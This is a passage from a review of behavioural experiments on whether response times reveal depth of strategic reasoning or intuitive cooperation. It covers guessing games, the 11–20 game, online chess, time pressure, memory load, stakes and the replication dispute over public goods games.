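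The link between level and response time was much weaker among students who did badly on the reflection test. Each additional level added 5.7 seconds for students who did well but only 1.4 seconds for those who did badly, and the smaller figure wasn't significantly different from zero. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier suggest that some low scorers chose at random and landed near a level-k number by chance. This is consistent with the concern that many "level-2" guesses don't come from reasoning.

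Response times may still be informative for low scorers. The 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from about −2.7 to 5.4 seconds, which includes the average effect for the whole group, and the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant.

### Smaller differences in the 11–20 game

The students played the 11–20 game with boxes, as in the experiment by Goeree and his co-authors. They played the ordinary version and a flat one, in which every box except the 20 holds the same amount, either 17 or 14, so undercutting by more than one step costs nothing extra. Each student played each version four times, with different bonuses and amounts.

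Decisions took about 10 seconds on average, and each additional level of reasoning added 0.66 seconds in the ordinary version and 0.62 in the flat one. Practice had a larger effect than level, as each further game cut the time by about 0.9 seconds in the ordinary version and 1.0 in the flat one. A researcher who ignored the order of play could therefore easily mistake an early decision for a deeper one.

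Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier worried that students might take the obvious 20 very quickly, which would create a trend even if time were unrelated to level among the other choices. They therefore allowed level 0 to depart from the line, and estimated that in the ordinary version it was 2.3 seconds slower than the line implied. This result is awkward because, by that estimate, a student who took the 20 needed about as long as one who chose level 3 or 4, and longer than one who chose level 1.

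That shouldn't happen if taking the 20 means not thinking strategically. Perhaps some of these students considered undercutting but preferred the certain 20 to the risk. Their choices would then count as level 0 even though they had reasoned about the opponent.

As in the guessing game, the link between level and time in the ordinary version came from students with high reflection scores. Each additional level added 1.4 seconds to their response times and 0.1 seconds to the others'. The gap remained when Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier compared each student's decisions only with her own other decisions, so it can't be explained just by careful people being slow and also choosing higher levels. In the flat version, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

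Response times were most useful in the extreme version, where many people chose the box at the far left, which counts as level 9. If each step took 0.66 seconds, as in the ordinary version, a level-9 choice would take about 5.3 seconds longer than a level-1 choice. But response time didn't rise with level once the researchers separated out the students who took the 20, who were about 3.5 seconds faster. This supports the simpler explanation that people chose the far-left box because it paid nearly as much as the 20 and might win a bonus.

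### What happened when the bonus doubled

When the bonus rose from 20 to 40 points, students chose slightly higher levels, as Alaoui and Penta's model predicts. The average level rose from 1.51 to 1.71 in the ordinary version and from 1.46 to 1.58 in the flat one.

If each step took a fixed time, the higher bonus should have raised response times or left them unchanged in both versions. Response times rose by 1.9 seconds in the flat version but fell by 2.4 seconds in the ordinary version. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier conclude that people take each step faster when it is worth more. In the ordinary version, each additional level of reasoning added 1.2 seconds with the low bonus and only 0.2 seconds with the high one.

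The fall in the ordinary version is good evidence against a fixed time per step. The evidence that steps speed up is weaker, because the change in time per level had a p-value of 0.058 and was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers compared each student only with herself. In the flat version, the bonus barely changed the time per level.

The faster choices in the ordinary version have another possible explanation. If opponents chose as Arad and Rubinstein's students did, asking for 17 would earn 3 points more than asking for 20 with the low bonus, and 9 points more with the high bonus. A player comparing those two options, without following any chain, would find the choice easier with the high bonus.

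The rise in response time in the flat version is harder to explain. Students' average level rose by only 0.12, and each level added about 0.7 seconds, so the extra steps that show up in choices account for less than a tenth of a second. The other 1.8 seconds must come from reasoning that didn't change the choice, or from something outside the model.

Lowering the amount in the other boxes of the flat version from 17 to 14 also made students slower, by 1.9 seconds, even though they chose lower levels. A fixed time per step can't explain this either, since fewer steps should take less time. Leaving the 20 now means giving up 6 points instead of 3, so the result fits the idea that people are slower when they gain less from a step. When Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier looked only at levels 0 and 1, the first step took longer with the lower amount, though again the evidence was marginal (p = 0.077).

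### The same players over ten rounds

Gill and Prowse had 780 students at the University of Arizona play ten rounds of a guessing game. The repeated rounds let them tell whether a slow player was slow by nature or had found a particular decision hard, which a single round can't show. The students stayed in the same groups of three. In each round, the student whose number was closest to 70% of the group's average won $6, and afterwards the students saw everyone's choices.

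Players had 90 seconds to choose, and anyone who finished early had to wait for the rest, so they had little to gain from rushing. Even so, they made about a quarter of their choices within three seconds. The average response time was 27 seconds and hardly changed over the ten rounds.

Gill and Prowse assigned each student a level based on her choices in rounds 2 to 10, using a version of the level-k model in which players learn from earlier rounds. Students at level 2 or above thought for about 3 seconds longer than the others. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning predicted level but not thinking time, and personality didn't predict thinking time either.

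Students who thought for longer also did better. A student whose average time was a minute longer than another's won about 6 percentage points more of her rounds, earned 38 cents more per round and chose numbers about 2 points lower.

### Which situations take longer

To compare a student with herself, Gill and Prowse sorted the rounds into eleven situations. The situation depended on what the student had earned in the previous round, how her number had ranked within the group, and whether all three players had chosen 0. They then estimated

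time = situation effect + person effect + round effect + noise.

The person effect removes the difference between habitually fast and slow students, and the round effect removes any general speeding up or slowing down across rounds. The remaining variation shows how long a typical student takes in each situation, which Gill and Prowse call the situation's strategic complexity.

Students took about 15 seconds after a round in which everyone had chosen 0, and 30 seconds after winning the whole prize with the middle number. In the other nine situations they took between 25 and 29 seconds, so response times outside the equilibrium differed by only about 5 seconds. Calling the slower situations more complex also assumes that people don't give up on the hardest ones, but in Gonçalves's model they might.

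Gill and Prowse next asked whether every student adjusts to the situation. They assumed that each student belongs to one of two types and used a mixture regression to estimate how each type behaves and how common it is.

| | Adjusts to the situation | Hardly adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 63% | 37% |
| Extra time when a situation's complexity rises by 1 second | 1.31 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
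| Standard deviation of the remaining variation | 23 seconds | 6 seconds |

Each additional level raised the chance that a student was the adjusting type by about 3 percentage points, so level is weakly linked to a pattern in response times that isn't just slowness. The response times of students who adjust also vary by 23 seconds for reasons unrelated to the situation (last row of the table), so a single long time from one of them is hard to interpret.

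### Why thinking longer can go with both winning and losing

Gill and Prowse looked at students who had faced the same situation more than once. When a student thought a minute longer than she usually did in that situation, her chance of winning was about 6 percentage points lower. She was also more likely to raise her number from the previous round and less likely to choose 0. Yet students whose average thinking time was a minute longer won about 6 percentage points more often.

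Both results can hold, because one compares different people and the other compares different rounds for the same person. For example, suppose a careful player and a hasty player each face easy and hard decisions equally often.

| | Easy decisions | Hard decisions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful player | 30 seconds, wins 45% | 60 seconds, wins 42% | 45 seconds, wins 43.5% |
| Hasty player | 10 seconds, wins 43% | 40 seconds, wins 40% | 25 seconds, wins 41.5% |

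The careful player takes 20 seconds longer on average than the hasty player and wins 2 percentage points more often, a gain of 6 points per extra minute. But each player takes 30 seconds longer over hard decisions than easy ones and wins 3 points less often, a drop of 6 points per extra minute. If we only know that someone took 40 seconds, we can't tell whether she is a careful player who thought a little longer than usual about an easy decision or a hasty player who got stuck on a hard one.

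Gill and Prowse give a similar explanation for the within-person result. In Alaoui and Penta's later work, a step that takes more effort can also take more time, so a player who finds a decision hard may take longer but complete fewer steps. Evidence-accumulation models offer another explanation, since people who can stop whenever they like tend to decide quickly when the evidence is clear.

Either way, the result doesn't mean that the students would have done better if they had hurried. They also don't seem to have been sacrificing one round to do better later, because taking a long time in one round had no detectable effect on their success over the next two. The estimated loss of 6 percentage points in the same round is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from almost no effect to a loss of about 11 points.

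### Chess players and the value of thinking

A computer can give a good estimate of how much a chess player would gain from more thought, whereas in the guessing game that gain depends on what the other players do and can't be known in advance. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues used such estimates to test whether people think longer in positions where more thought would help them more. They analysed 12.5 million games from the website Lichess, which records the time for every move.

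For each position, they asked the chess program Stockfish for the move it would choose after a very shallow search and the move it would choose after a deep one. They then used the deep search to judge both moves:

benefit of thinking = value of the deep-search move − value of the shallow-search move.

Each value is the chance of winning, ignoring the clock. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit of thinking is zero. The benefit is high in one example, where the shallow search chooses to take a pawn with the queen but the deep search shows that this allows a winning attack.

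At every speed of play, players took longer when the benefit was larger. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move increased by about 0.7 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. For individual players within a game, the correlation between time and benefit was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation was somewhat higher for stronger players, which suggests that knowing when to think is part of being good at chess.

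Players can't know the benefit of thinking before they have done it, so Russek and colleagues calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look similar at first and a deeper search could easily change their ranking. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players slowed down even in positions where deep search would only have confirmed their first idea, if they had good reason to be unsure.

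Russek and colleagues compared similar chess positions with different amounts of time on the clock to estimate how much each second used reduced a player's chance of winning. The reduction grew more than proportionally with the time spent, and it was larger when less time was left. It therefore makes sense to spend longer on more valuable decisions, but not in proportion to their value, and this is roughly what players did.

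These results support the general idea behind Alaoui and Penta's model, that people think more when thinking is worth more. They don't show that response time measures the number of reasoning steps. Positions where a shallow search goes wrong are also those where the right move is hard to see, so difficulty and the value of thinking rise together. A chess player may also hurry for reasons unrelated to either. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) models one such reason, which is that her opponent can use her thinking time to prepare a reply without using up his own.

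Long thinking times in chess can also be a sign of a close decision. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that strong players in fast games on the same website thought longest when the computer's evaluation put the best move only about a tenth of a pawn ahead. Missing the best move then loses very little, so much of this time probably reflects how hard it was to choose, as evidence-accumulation models predict, rather than how much there was to gain.

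### Judging one player from her time

A difference of a few seconds per level is enough to show that response time and level are related across hundreds of students, but it is much less useful for inferring a single player's level. In Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's guessing game, the regression implies that response times among students at the same level had a standard deviation of roughly 15 seconds, about three times the effect of one level.

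If times at each level follow a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen level-2 player would take longer than a randomly chosen level-1 player about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if level made no difference. Even a level-3 player would take longer than a level-0 player only about 76% of the time. About a quarter of level-0 players would be slower than the average level-2 player.

Gill and Prowse's data imply an even smaller difference, although they averaged each student's time over many rounds. These averages had a standard deviation of roughly 20 seconds across students, while students at level 2 or above took only about 3 seconds longer on average than those at lower levels. The probability that a randomly chosen student from the higher group would have a longer average time than one from the lower group is therefore only about 54%.

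Some of this spread comes from people's habitual pace. In the Cologne experiment, students who were fast in the ordinary 11–20 game also tended to be fast in the flat one, with a correlation of 0.48. Researchers who have timed the same person over several decisions can allow for this, and for practice, by comparing each response time with that person's own standard. But in Gill and Prowse's experiment, students chose worse when they were slow by their own standards, so a long time may still mean that a player was struggling rather than thinking further ahead.

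## Experiments that change the time limit, the mental load or the stakes

In the Cologne guessing game, students who made higher-level guesses took longer, but the extra time may not have caused those guesses. A careful student may read the rules twice and also like clever-looking numbers, and would have chosen 22 however long she took. Another may settle on 22 after ten seconds and spend twenty more checking it.

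Experimenters can change how much people are able or willing to think, and assign people to the conditions at random. Random assignment puts about as many careful students in each condition, so a difference in choices beyond chance must come from the condition. In terms of Alaoui and Penta's model, a time limit cuts reasoning short, a memory task raises the effort each step takes, and higher stakes raise the value of each step. If choices come from steps of reasoning, a time limit or a memory task should lower people's levels of reasoning, and higher stakes should raise them.

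### Fifteen seconds to read and decide

Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, compared two groups of 80 students in Innsbruck. Both groups learned from the instructions only that they would choose a number, earn that many points and perhaps win a 20-point bonus. The range of numbers and the rule for the bonus appeared only on the decision screen, so that nobody could work out a choice in advance. One group had three minutes to read the screen and choose, and the other had 15 seconds.

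| Request | Equilibrium | Three minutes | Fifteen seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| 17 to 19 | 45% | 68% | 46% |
| 16 | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 25% | 6% | 20% |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 14% | 22% |

The two groups chose differently (p = 0.025). The three-minute group's choices differed significantly from the equilibrium, while the hurried group's did not (p = 0.18). By the usual way of counting steps, students with less time had a higher average level (3.7 versus 2.8), which is the opposite of what a step model predicts.

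It is much more likely that many of the hurried students chose more or less at random. Random requests average 15.5, which counts as level 4.5, so random choices in this game can look like several steps of reasoning. Lindner and Sutter could reject the hypothesis that everyone chose at random, but not that half did so while the other half played the equilibrium (p = 0.15).

Random choices by some students could explain the shift without equilibrium play. If 57% of the hurried students had picked at random and the rest had chosen like the three-minute group, 46% would have asked for 17 to 19, which is the observed share. This mixture predicts only 8% on 15, far below the actual 20%, but someone who is running out of time may well click near the middle of the range. The equilibrium fits worse, since it predicts 25% on 16, which 5% chose, and nothing on 11 to 14, which 22% chose.

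Lindner and Sutter say the match with equilibrium may be a coincidence. They suggest that quick choices are intuitive and that people are drawn to the higher sure payoffs as they think longer.

Another problem is that the analysis leaves out the 15 of 80 hurried students who missed the deadline. They may have been the ones working through the undercutting argument. If all 15 would have asked for 17 to 19, the share would have been 56%, and the fall from 68% about half as large.

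### Time pressure in other games

In *Time is money*, Kocher and Sutter (2006) had people play a guessing game repeatedly, with either 15 seconds per decision or a limit so loose that it hardly mattered. Those with more time approached the equilibrium faster and earned more. But first-round guesses, the only ones people made before seeing any results, hardly differed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that time pressure slows learning than that it makes people reason less deeply.

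Some of the players under time pressure earned more if they answered sooner. They were significantly quicker, and their decisions were no worse. Kocher and Sutter suspect that the money made them concentrate harder. If so, people can do the same amount of thinking in less time, and we can't use response times to compare how much people thought under different payment schemes.

*Complexity, attention, and choice in games under time constraints* (Spiliopoulos, Ortmann and Zhang, 2018) gives the clearest evidence of simpler reasoning under time pressure. The study used 29 games, each shown to players as a table of payoffs, and recorded which payoffs they looked at. Under tighter time limits, players were more likely to ignore the opponent's payoffs. More of them chose like level-1 players or picked the outcome best for both players together, and fewer chose the equilibrium.

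These changes are consistent with each other, because a level-1 player picks the option with the highest average payoff for herself and so doesn't need the opponent's payoffs. A level-2 player needs them to work out what a level-1 opponent would choose. Someone who never looked at them can't have reasoned this way, even if her choice matches that of a level-2 player. Using the simpler rules also didn't significantly reduce the players' earnings, so it was a sensible way to save time.

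### When everyone is in a hurry

If a person has 15 seconds to choose between two lotteries, the limit affects only her own thinking. In a game, a limit that everyone knows about also changes what the players expect of each other.

Suppose a player of the guessing game can easily take several steps of reasoning. With plenty of time, she expects the others to average 33, so she guesses 22. When everyone has only 15 seconds, she expects them to pick numbers at random and average 50, so she guesses 33. A researcher would record a fall from level 2 to level 1, although she has thought just as far as before.

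The same explanation could partly account for the results of Spiliopoulos and colleagues, if players knew that their opponents were also short of time. A player might ignore her opponent's payoffs because she has no time to study them, or because she thinks that her opponent has no time to use them and will pick at random, which would make those payoffs irrelevant.

Expectations explain less in the 11–20 game. Students who expected random opponents should have switched to 19, the best response to random play, but the share choosing 19 fell from 19% to 11%. Confusion seems the better explanation. *Cooperation in Public Good Games. Calculated or Confused?* (Goeschl and Lohse, 2018) raises the same concern about time pressure in public goods games.

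### Playing with a number in mind

A memory task makes thinking harder without shortening the time available. In *Cognitive load and strategic sophistication* (2016), Allred, Duffy and Smith asked 308 Rutgers University students to remember a string of three or nine zeros and ones while playing each game. Every student played some games with the short string and others with the long one, so the comparison doesn't depend on differences between students.

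In a guessing game with numbers from 0 to 10, students with the long string guessed higher, which counts as a lower level. In a version of the 11–20 game that ran from 1 to 10, they asked for about 0.6 less, which counts as a higher level. Allred and colleagues propose that the long string lowers students' level by making calculation harder, but also raises it by making them expect a sharper opponent, so they undercut further. The first effect would be stronger in the guessing game, where the calculation is more complicated.

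A simpler explanation is that the long string led some students to choose carelessly. Random choices average 5 in this guessing game, which is higher than most guesses, and 5.5 in the request game, which is lower than most requests. More random choices would therefore raise guesses and lower requests, which is what happened.

The researchers told 144 of the students which string their opponent had to remember, which could help separate the explanation based on carelessness from the one based on expectations. When the opponent had the short string, students with the long string asked for about 0.6 less than students with the short one. When the opponent had the long string, this difference almost vanished. Carelessness shouldn't depend on the opponent's string, so the pattern favours the explanation based on expectations, but the estimates are so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance.

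The long string was also a fairly mild burden. Before the games, each student did one simple addition while remembering each type of string. Students made 14 mistakes in 308 sums with the long string and 7 with the short one. The difference is not significant.

A 2020 experiment in the journal *Games* varied the player's mental load and her opponent's separately. It had 111 students in San Diego play 16 guessing games in fixed pairs, without feedback, while remembering three or seven letters. Everyone had to wait 90 seconds before submitting a guess, so students couldn't rush through the game to recall the letters sooner.

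When the opponent had seven letters to remember, giving the student seven letters instead of three lowered her level of reasoning in 40% of cases and raised it in 11%. This is what Alaoui and Penta's model predicts. But when the opponent had three letters, the student's higher load lowered her level in 21% of cases and raised it in 36%.

The second comparison may reflect differences between the games as much as the difference in load. The equilibrium was at the edge of the permitted range in the low-load game but not in the high-load one. Georganas and his co-authors found that a person's level hardly carries over from one such guessing game to another, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from a few extra letters.

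The students also played two games against a computer that they knew would play the equilibrium, which fixed their expectations of the opponent. In these games they reached higher levels with three letters to remember than with seven. With three letters, 48% of their guesses against other students were at a lower level than their guess against the computer, and fewer than 20% were at a higher level. Many students could evidently reason further than their choices against other students implied.

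A memory load doesn't always harm play against a computer. In *Cognitive Load and Mixed Strategies*, Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2024) used a repeated game of hide and seek, in which the equilibrium requires players to be unpredictable. They found no strong evidence that departures from equilibrium depended on the load. In the 2016 version, they reported some evidence that people with the higher load earned more, possibly because those with the lower load experimented too much.

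### Raising one player's stakes at a time

*Incentives and Strategic Behaviour* (Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, 2020) describes a way to change one player's incentive to think without changing her opponent's behaviour. Gonçalves also wrote the model in which people give up on hard problems. The experiment had 834 online participants in 2020, and the researchers added 880 in 2026. Each person played one of two games once, with no time limit. The table shows a player's points in the easier game.

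| Her choice | Opponent picks A | Opponent picks B | Opponent picks C | Opponent picks D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Whatever the opponent does, B earns more than C, and C earns more than D, so neither C nor D can be a best response. B earns the most on average against a random opponent, so it is the level-1 choice. A is the best response to B, so it is the level-2 choice. In the harder game, both 80s become 10s. Now only D is a bad choice whatever the opponent does, and C, B and A are the level-1, level-2 and level-3 choices.

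Each point gave a 1% chance of winning a larger prize instead of $2. The larger prize was $22 for some people and $2.50 for others, so a point was worth 20 cents or half a cent. Both groups saw the same numbers on the screen. Increasing the larger prize raises every payoff in the same proportion, whereas raising the bonus in the 11–20 game makes undercutting more attractive relative to the safe 20.

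The researchers matched some low-stakes players with each other. A high-stakes player could then face someone from this group, whose own payoff depended on another low-stakes player. She therefore knew that her opponent had no reason to react to her high stakes. The researchers did the same in reverse for low-stakes players facing high-stakes opponents. The next table compares low-stakes and high-stakes players who all faced opponents from the same low-stakes group.

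| | Easier game, low stakes | Easier game, high stakes | Harder game, low stakes | Harder game, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that are never a best response | 28% | 15% | 11% | 6% |
| Level 1 | 40% | 35% | 43% | 37% |
| Level 2 | 32% | 50% | 32% | 43% |
| Level 3 | n/a | n/a | 14% | 14% |
| Average response time | 66 seconds | 82 seconds | 55 seconds | 94 seconds |

Raising a player's own stakes moved people towards level 2 in both games and increased response times by roughly 45%, after adjusting for the opponent's stakes and personal characteristics. The standard level-k model can't explain the shift towards level 2, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same number doesn't change any best response. Raising the opponent's stakes had no clear effect on choices, but in the harder game it made people take almost 20% longer.

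Level 3 stayed at 14%, and Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves think the complexity of the harder game limited the effect of higher stakes. But against the choices that low-stakes opponents made, the level-2 option earned about 48 points on average and the level-3 option about 34, so a player who had worked out all three steps and judged her opponent correctly would have chosen level 2.

People also estimated the probability of each of their opponent's choices, and could earn money for accuracy. In the easier game, higher stakes led them to assign about 8 percentage points less to C and D, and about 5 points more to A. Their opponents came from the same groups whatever their own stakes were, so their expectations must have changed because they had thought more about the game. Expectations are therefore partly a product of reasoning too.

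Higher stakes also raised the share of people who chose the best response to their own stated beliefs, by 21 percentage points in the easier game and 16 in the harder one. Some of the rise in levels may therefore come from fewer careless choices rather than from extra steps of reasoning.

In the easier game, people who took twice as long as others with the same stakes were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the best response to what opponents actually did. In the harder game, they were 8 points more likely to do so. Higher stakes raised that probability by 20 points in the easier game and 13 in the harder one. When Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves compared people who took equally long, the increases were 14 and 9 points. So about 30% of the effect of higher stakes was associated with longer response times. This doesn't show that the extra time caused that part of the effect,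 because the researchers randomly assigned only the stakes, and people chose how long to take.

The same matching would solve the problem of shared time limits. A player with 15 seconds could face an opponent from a group in which everyone had three minutes and played only against each other. If she knew this and still chose a lower level than three-minute players facing the same group, other people's haste couldn't be the reason. She would also need to practise on similar games beforehand, so that she could spend the 15 seconds reasoning rather than reading the rules.

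## Fast and slow choices in cooperation games

The longest dispute about what response times can show concerns generosity rather than levels of reasoning, and it began with public goods games. In a common version, each of four players receives $4 and decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally among them. A player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar she contributes, so she earns most by giving nothing, but the group earns most if everyone gives everything.

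In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that among 212 people who played such a game online, those who decided faster contributed more. They also ran experiments in which some players had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds, and the players who had to hurry contributed more. According to Coricelli and colleagues, Rand and his co-authors concluded that people cooperate intuitively and that free riding takes time and mental effort.

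Their argument relies on dual-process theory, which holds that people have a fast, automatic way of deciding and a slow, deliberate one. Even if intuitive choices are usually fast, it doesn't follow that fast choices are usually intuitive, because people can choose quickly for other reasons. Inferring a mental process from a measure such as response time is called reverse inference. Taking a slow guess of 22 as a sign of two steps of reasoning is also a reverse inference, so most of the objections to Rand's conclusion apply to it too.

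### Leaving out people who missed the deadline

Rand and his co-authors excluded about half of the players under time pressure because they took longer than 10 seconds. Tinghög and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that neither of the two time-pressure experiments showed a significant difference when everyone was included. Rand and his co-authors replied that the difference was significant when the two experiments were combined. In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014), Peter Verkoeijen and Samantha Bouwmeester failed to replicate the effect.

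*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) gives the results from 21 laboratories in 12 countries that repeated the laboratory experiment with 3,596 people, using a procedure Rand helped design. The table shows how much more the hurried players contributed than those who had to wait, in percentage points of the maximum contribution.

| Players included | Original experiment | Replication |
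|---|---|---|
| Only those who obeyed the time rule | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |

In the replication, 66% of the hurried players missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the others answered too soon. Excluding these players removes most of the slow people from the hurried group and almost none from the other. Suppose the deadline changes nobody's contribution, and the third of people fast enough to meet it give 15 points more than everyone else. The exclusions alone would then produce a gap of about 11 points between the groups, close to the one in the table.

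Including everyone avoids this bias but could hide a real effect, since a deadline can't do much if people ignore it. But if the deadline had raised giving by 10 points among the third who met it and changed nothing for the others, the average for the whole hurried group would have risen by about 3.5 points, whereas it was actually slightly lower.

Rand accepted that the replication raised important questions about whether time pressure has any causal effect. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, he called the results ambiguous and offered further analyses to argue that selection didn't explain the whole gap. His meta-analysis of 51 studies, published a year earlier, had found that intuition was associated with more cooperation in games where keeping the money always pays more, though the results varied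 widely. But *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) notes that 12 of the 27 studies in the meta-analysis that manipulated time came from groups with no link to Rand's, and none of those 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation.

That 2018 paper reports an experiment designed to get more people to obey the time rule, and it found more cooperation under time pressure. A year later, *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* reported no significant effect. In *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (2022), time pressure raised cooperation in the first rounds of a repeated game, but the effect didn't last.

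Ten seconds may also be too long to force an intuitive choice, especially if people can think while they read the instructions. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) started the clock on the instruction screen and required extremely quick choices, and cooperation fell. Overall, the evidence that time pressure makes people more generous is weak.

### Changing the return on a contribution

The original correlation between fast decisions and large contributions may reflect how clearly people prefer one option. Evidence-accumulation models predict that people decide faster when their preference is clear. Generous choices will therefore tend to be faster than selfish ones if most people in an experiment find giving attractive, and slower if most find it unattractive.

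Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, tested this by changing how much each player received for every unit anyone contributed. In Rand's game, the return was 0.5. They also used 0.3, which makes giving expensive and not very helpful, and 0.9, which makes it cheap and very helpful. Each of the 175 students in Zurich played all three versions with no time limit. The researchers then split the students into a faster and a slower half for each version.

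| Return per unit | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Selfish students decided faster when the return was low, and generous students decided faster when it was high. At a return of 0.5, the difference wasn't significant, but it ran in the opposite direction to Rand's result for the same return. Krajbich and colleagues attribute the reversal to the average contribution, which was slightly below half in Zurich and slightly above half in Rand's data.

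They found the same thing in choices between $25 now and a larger amount later. Over all 216 questions, people took about equally long to choose either option. In the 140 questions where $25 now was fairly attractive, people chose it significantly faster than the later amount. Researchers who had asked only those questions might have concluded that impatience is intuitive.

In another task, 25 people repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with someone else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but people who mostly chose generously tended to be faster when they were generous. The overall difference disappeared once Krajbich and colleagues accounted for how strongly each person preferred one division to the other.

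### Why middling contributions are slow

In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) offer a related explanation, arguing that people decide slowly when they feel torn. In their studies, people who gave nearly everything or nearly nothing decided faster than people who gave a middling amount.

If so, a correlation between speed and generosity depends on which extreme is more common. Suppose 40% of players quickly give everything, 20% quickly give nothing and 40% slowly give half. The fast players then give 67% on average and the slow ones 50%. If instead 20% quickly give everything and 40% quickly give nothing, the fast players give 33% on average, and the correlation changes sign even though each choice takes as long as before.

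### Mistakes that look like generosity

In the standard public goods game, someone who misunderstands the rules or clicks carelessly can only err towards giving, since the selfish choice is to give nothing. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed a game that separates mistakes from generosity. Players had $10 each and could contribute any whole number of dollars. Whatever the others did, a player earned most by contributing $3 in one version and $7 in the other. In both versions, the group earned most if everyone contributed $9.

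Contributing less than the selfish amount reduced everyone's earnings, including the player's own. Neither a selfish person nor a generous one would want that, so Recalde and colleagues counted such contributions as mistakes. A $5 contribution was therefore generous when the selfish amount was $3 but a mistake when it was $7.

In Pittsburgh, 160 students each played one of the two versions at their own pace. In the $3 version, students who thought a minute longer contributed $1.14 less on average, so fast students looked more generous, as in Rand's data. Fast students looked less generous in the $7 version, where an additional minute of thought was associated with contributing $0.96 more.

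Fast students contributed about the same amounts in the two versions, as if the payoffs hardly mattered to them. They made more mistakes in both, while slow students were more likely to choose exactly the selfish amount. Recalde and colleagues found the same pattern when they imposed time limits and delays. The result also held in a simpler game, in which fast players gave less even though giving everything was best for both the player and the group.

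Strength of preference doesn't explain these results well. It predicts that people will quickly choose the option most of them find attractive, but the most popular choice in each version was the selfish amount, and slow students were more likely to choose it. Mistakes don't explain the results from Zurich. The faster half's contributions there rose from 14% to 70% as the return on giving increased, and people choosing carelessly wouldn't respond to the return like that.

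The two experiments' results probably differ because one game was harder to understand. The students in Pittsburgh had to find their best choice in a payoff table, while those in Zurich faced a simple rule. Krajbich and colleagues also dropped the 29 people who failed questions about the rule. In an easy game, fast choices may come mostly from people with clear preferences, while in a hard game they may come mostly from confused people. The guessing game is probably closer to the hard game for most people.

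### Habits, and what the defenders reply

Rand and his colleagues have a more flexible version of their theory, the social heuristics hypothesis, in which people's first impulse is to do what usually benefits them in daily life. Most people benefit from cooperating with those they know, so they are inclined to cooperate in the laboratory too, until they have time to notice that nobody there can reward or punish them. People who have learned from experience that selfishness benefits them should have selfish impulses instead.

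Players' earlier experience with cooperation games could explain some of the failed replications. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, cite evidence that time pressure has a weaker effect on people who have played such games before, since they have learned that selfishness pays in them. In their own experiment, time pressure increased cooperation when the instructions presented the game as a competition, but not with the standard wording. Cone and Rand concluded that people weren't simply following a norm suggested by the instructions. However, a theory that allows the effect to depend on experience and wording is harder to refute.

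Nishi and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2017 by comparing online players in the United States and India. When participants played repeatedly within a social network, the Americans cooperated 75% of the time and the Indians 44%. Cooperative choices were faster in the United States, and selfish choices were faster in India. The hypothesis predicts this pattern if cooperation is the habit in the United States and selfishness is the habit in India.

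Strength of preference also predicts this, as Coricelli and colleagues point out. If more of the Indian players preferred the selfish option, they would choose it faster even without a habit. Changing the return within one population is a better test, because a habit formed over years shouldn't reverse between one screen and the next. The faster students in Zurich switched from selfish to generous when the return rose, which favours preference over habit.

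Other defenders have tried to rule out simpler explanations. Cappelen and colleagues found that people who shared money fairly decided faster than those who kept it, even after adjusting for scores on a reasoning test and for how quickly people answered questions about themselves. These adjustments account for people who are always quick, but not for those who are quick because they have a clear preference in this game.

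Researchers can also impose a delay, which avoids the problem of people missing a deadline. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Grimm and Mengel (2011) made people wait about 10 minutes before responding to an offer, and many more accepted than usual. Careless mistakes are an unlikely explanation because there are only two possible responses. The result supports the idea of an emotional first reaction, and it comes from changing the time available rather than sorting people into fast and slow.

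*Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016) defends dual-process theory. It describes automatic processes as triggered by a stimulus alone, and deliberate processes as using working memory and able to override the automatic answer. In some versions of the theory, people deliberate when two responses conflict, so they are slow whichever response they choose. This fits Evans's finding that people who contributed intermediate amounts were slow. But this account keeps dual-process theory by giving up Rand's inference, because fast generous and fast selfish choices could both come from people who felt no conflict.

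### Response time alongside a reflection test

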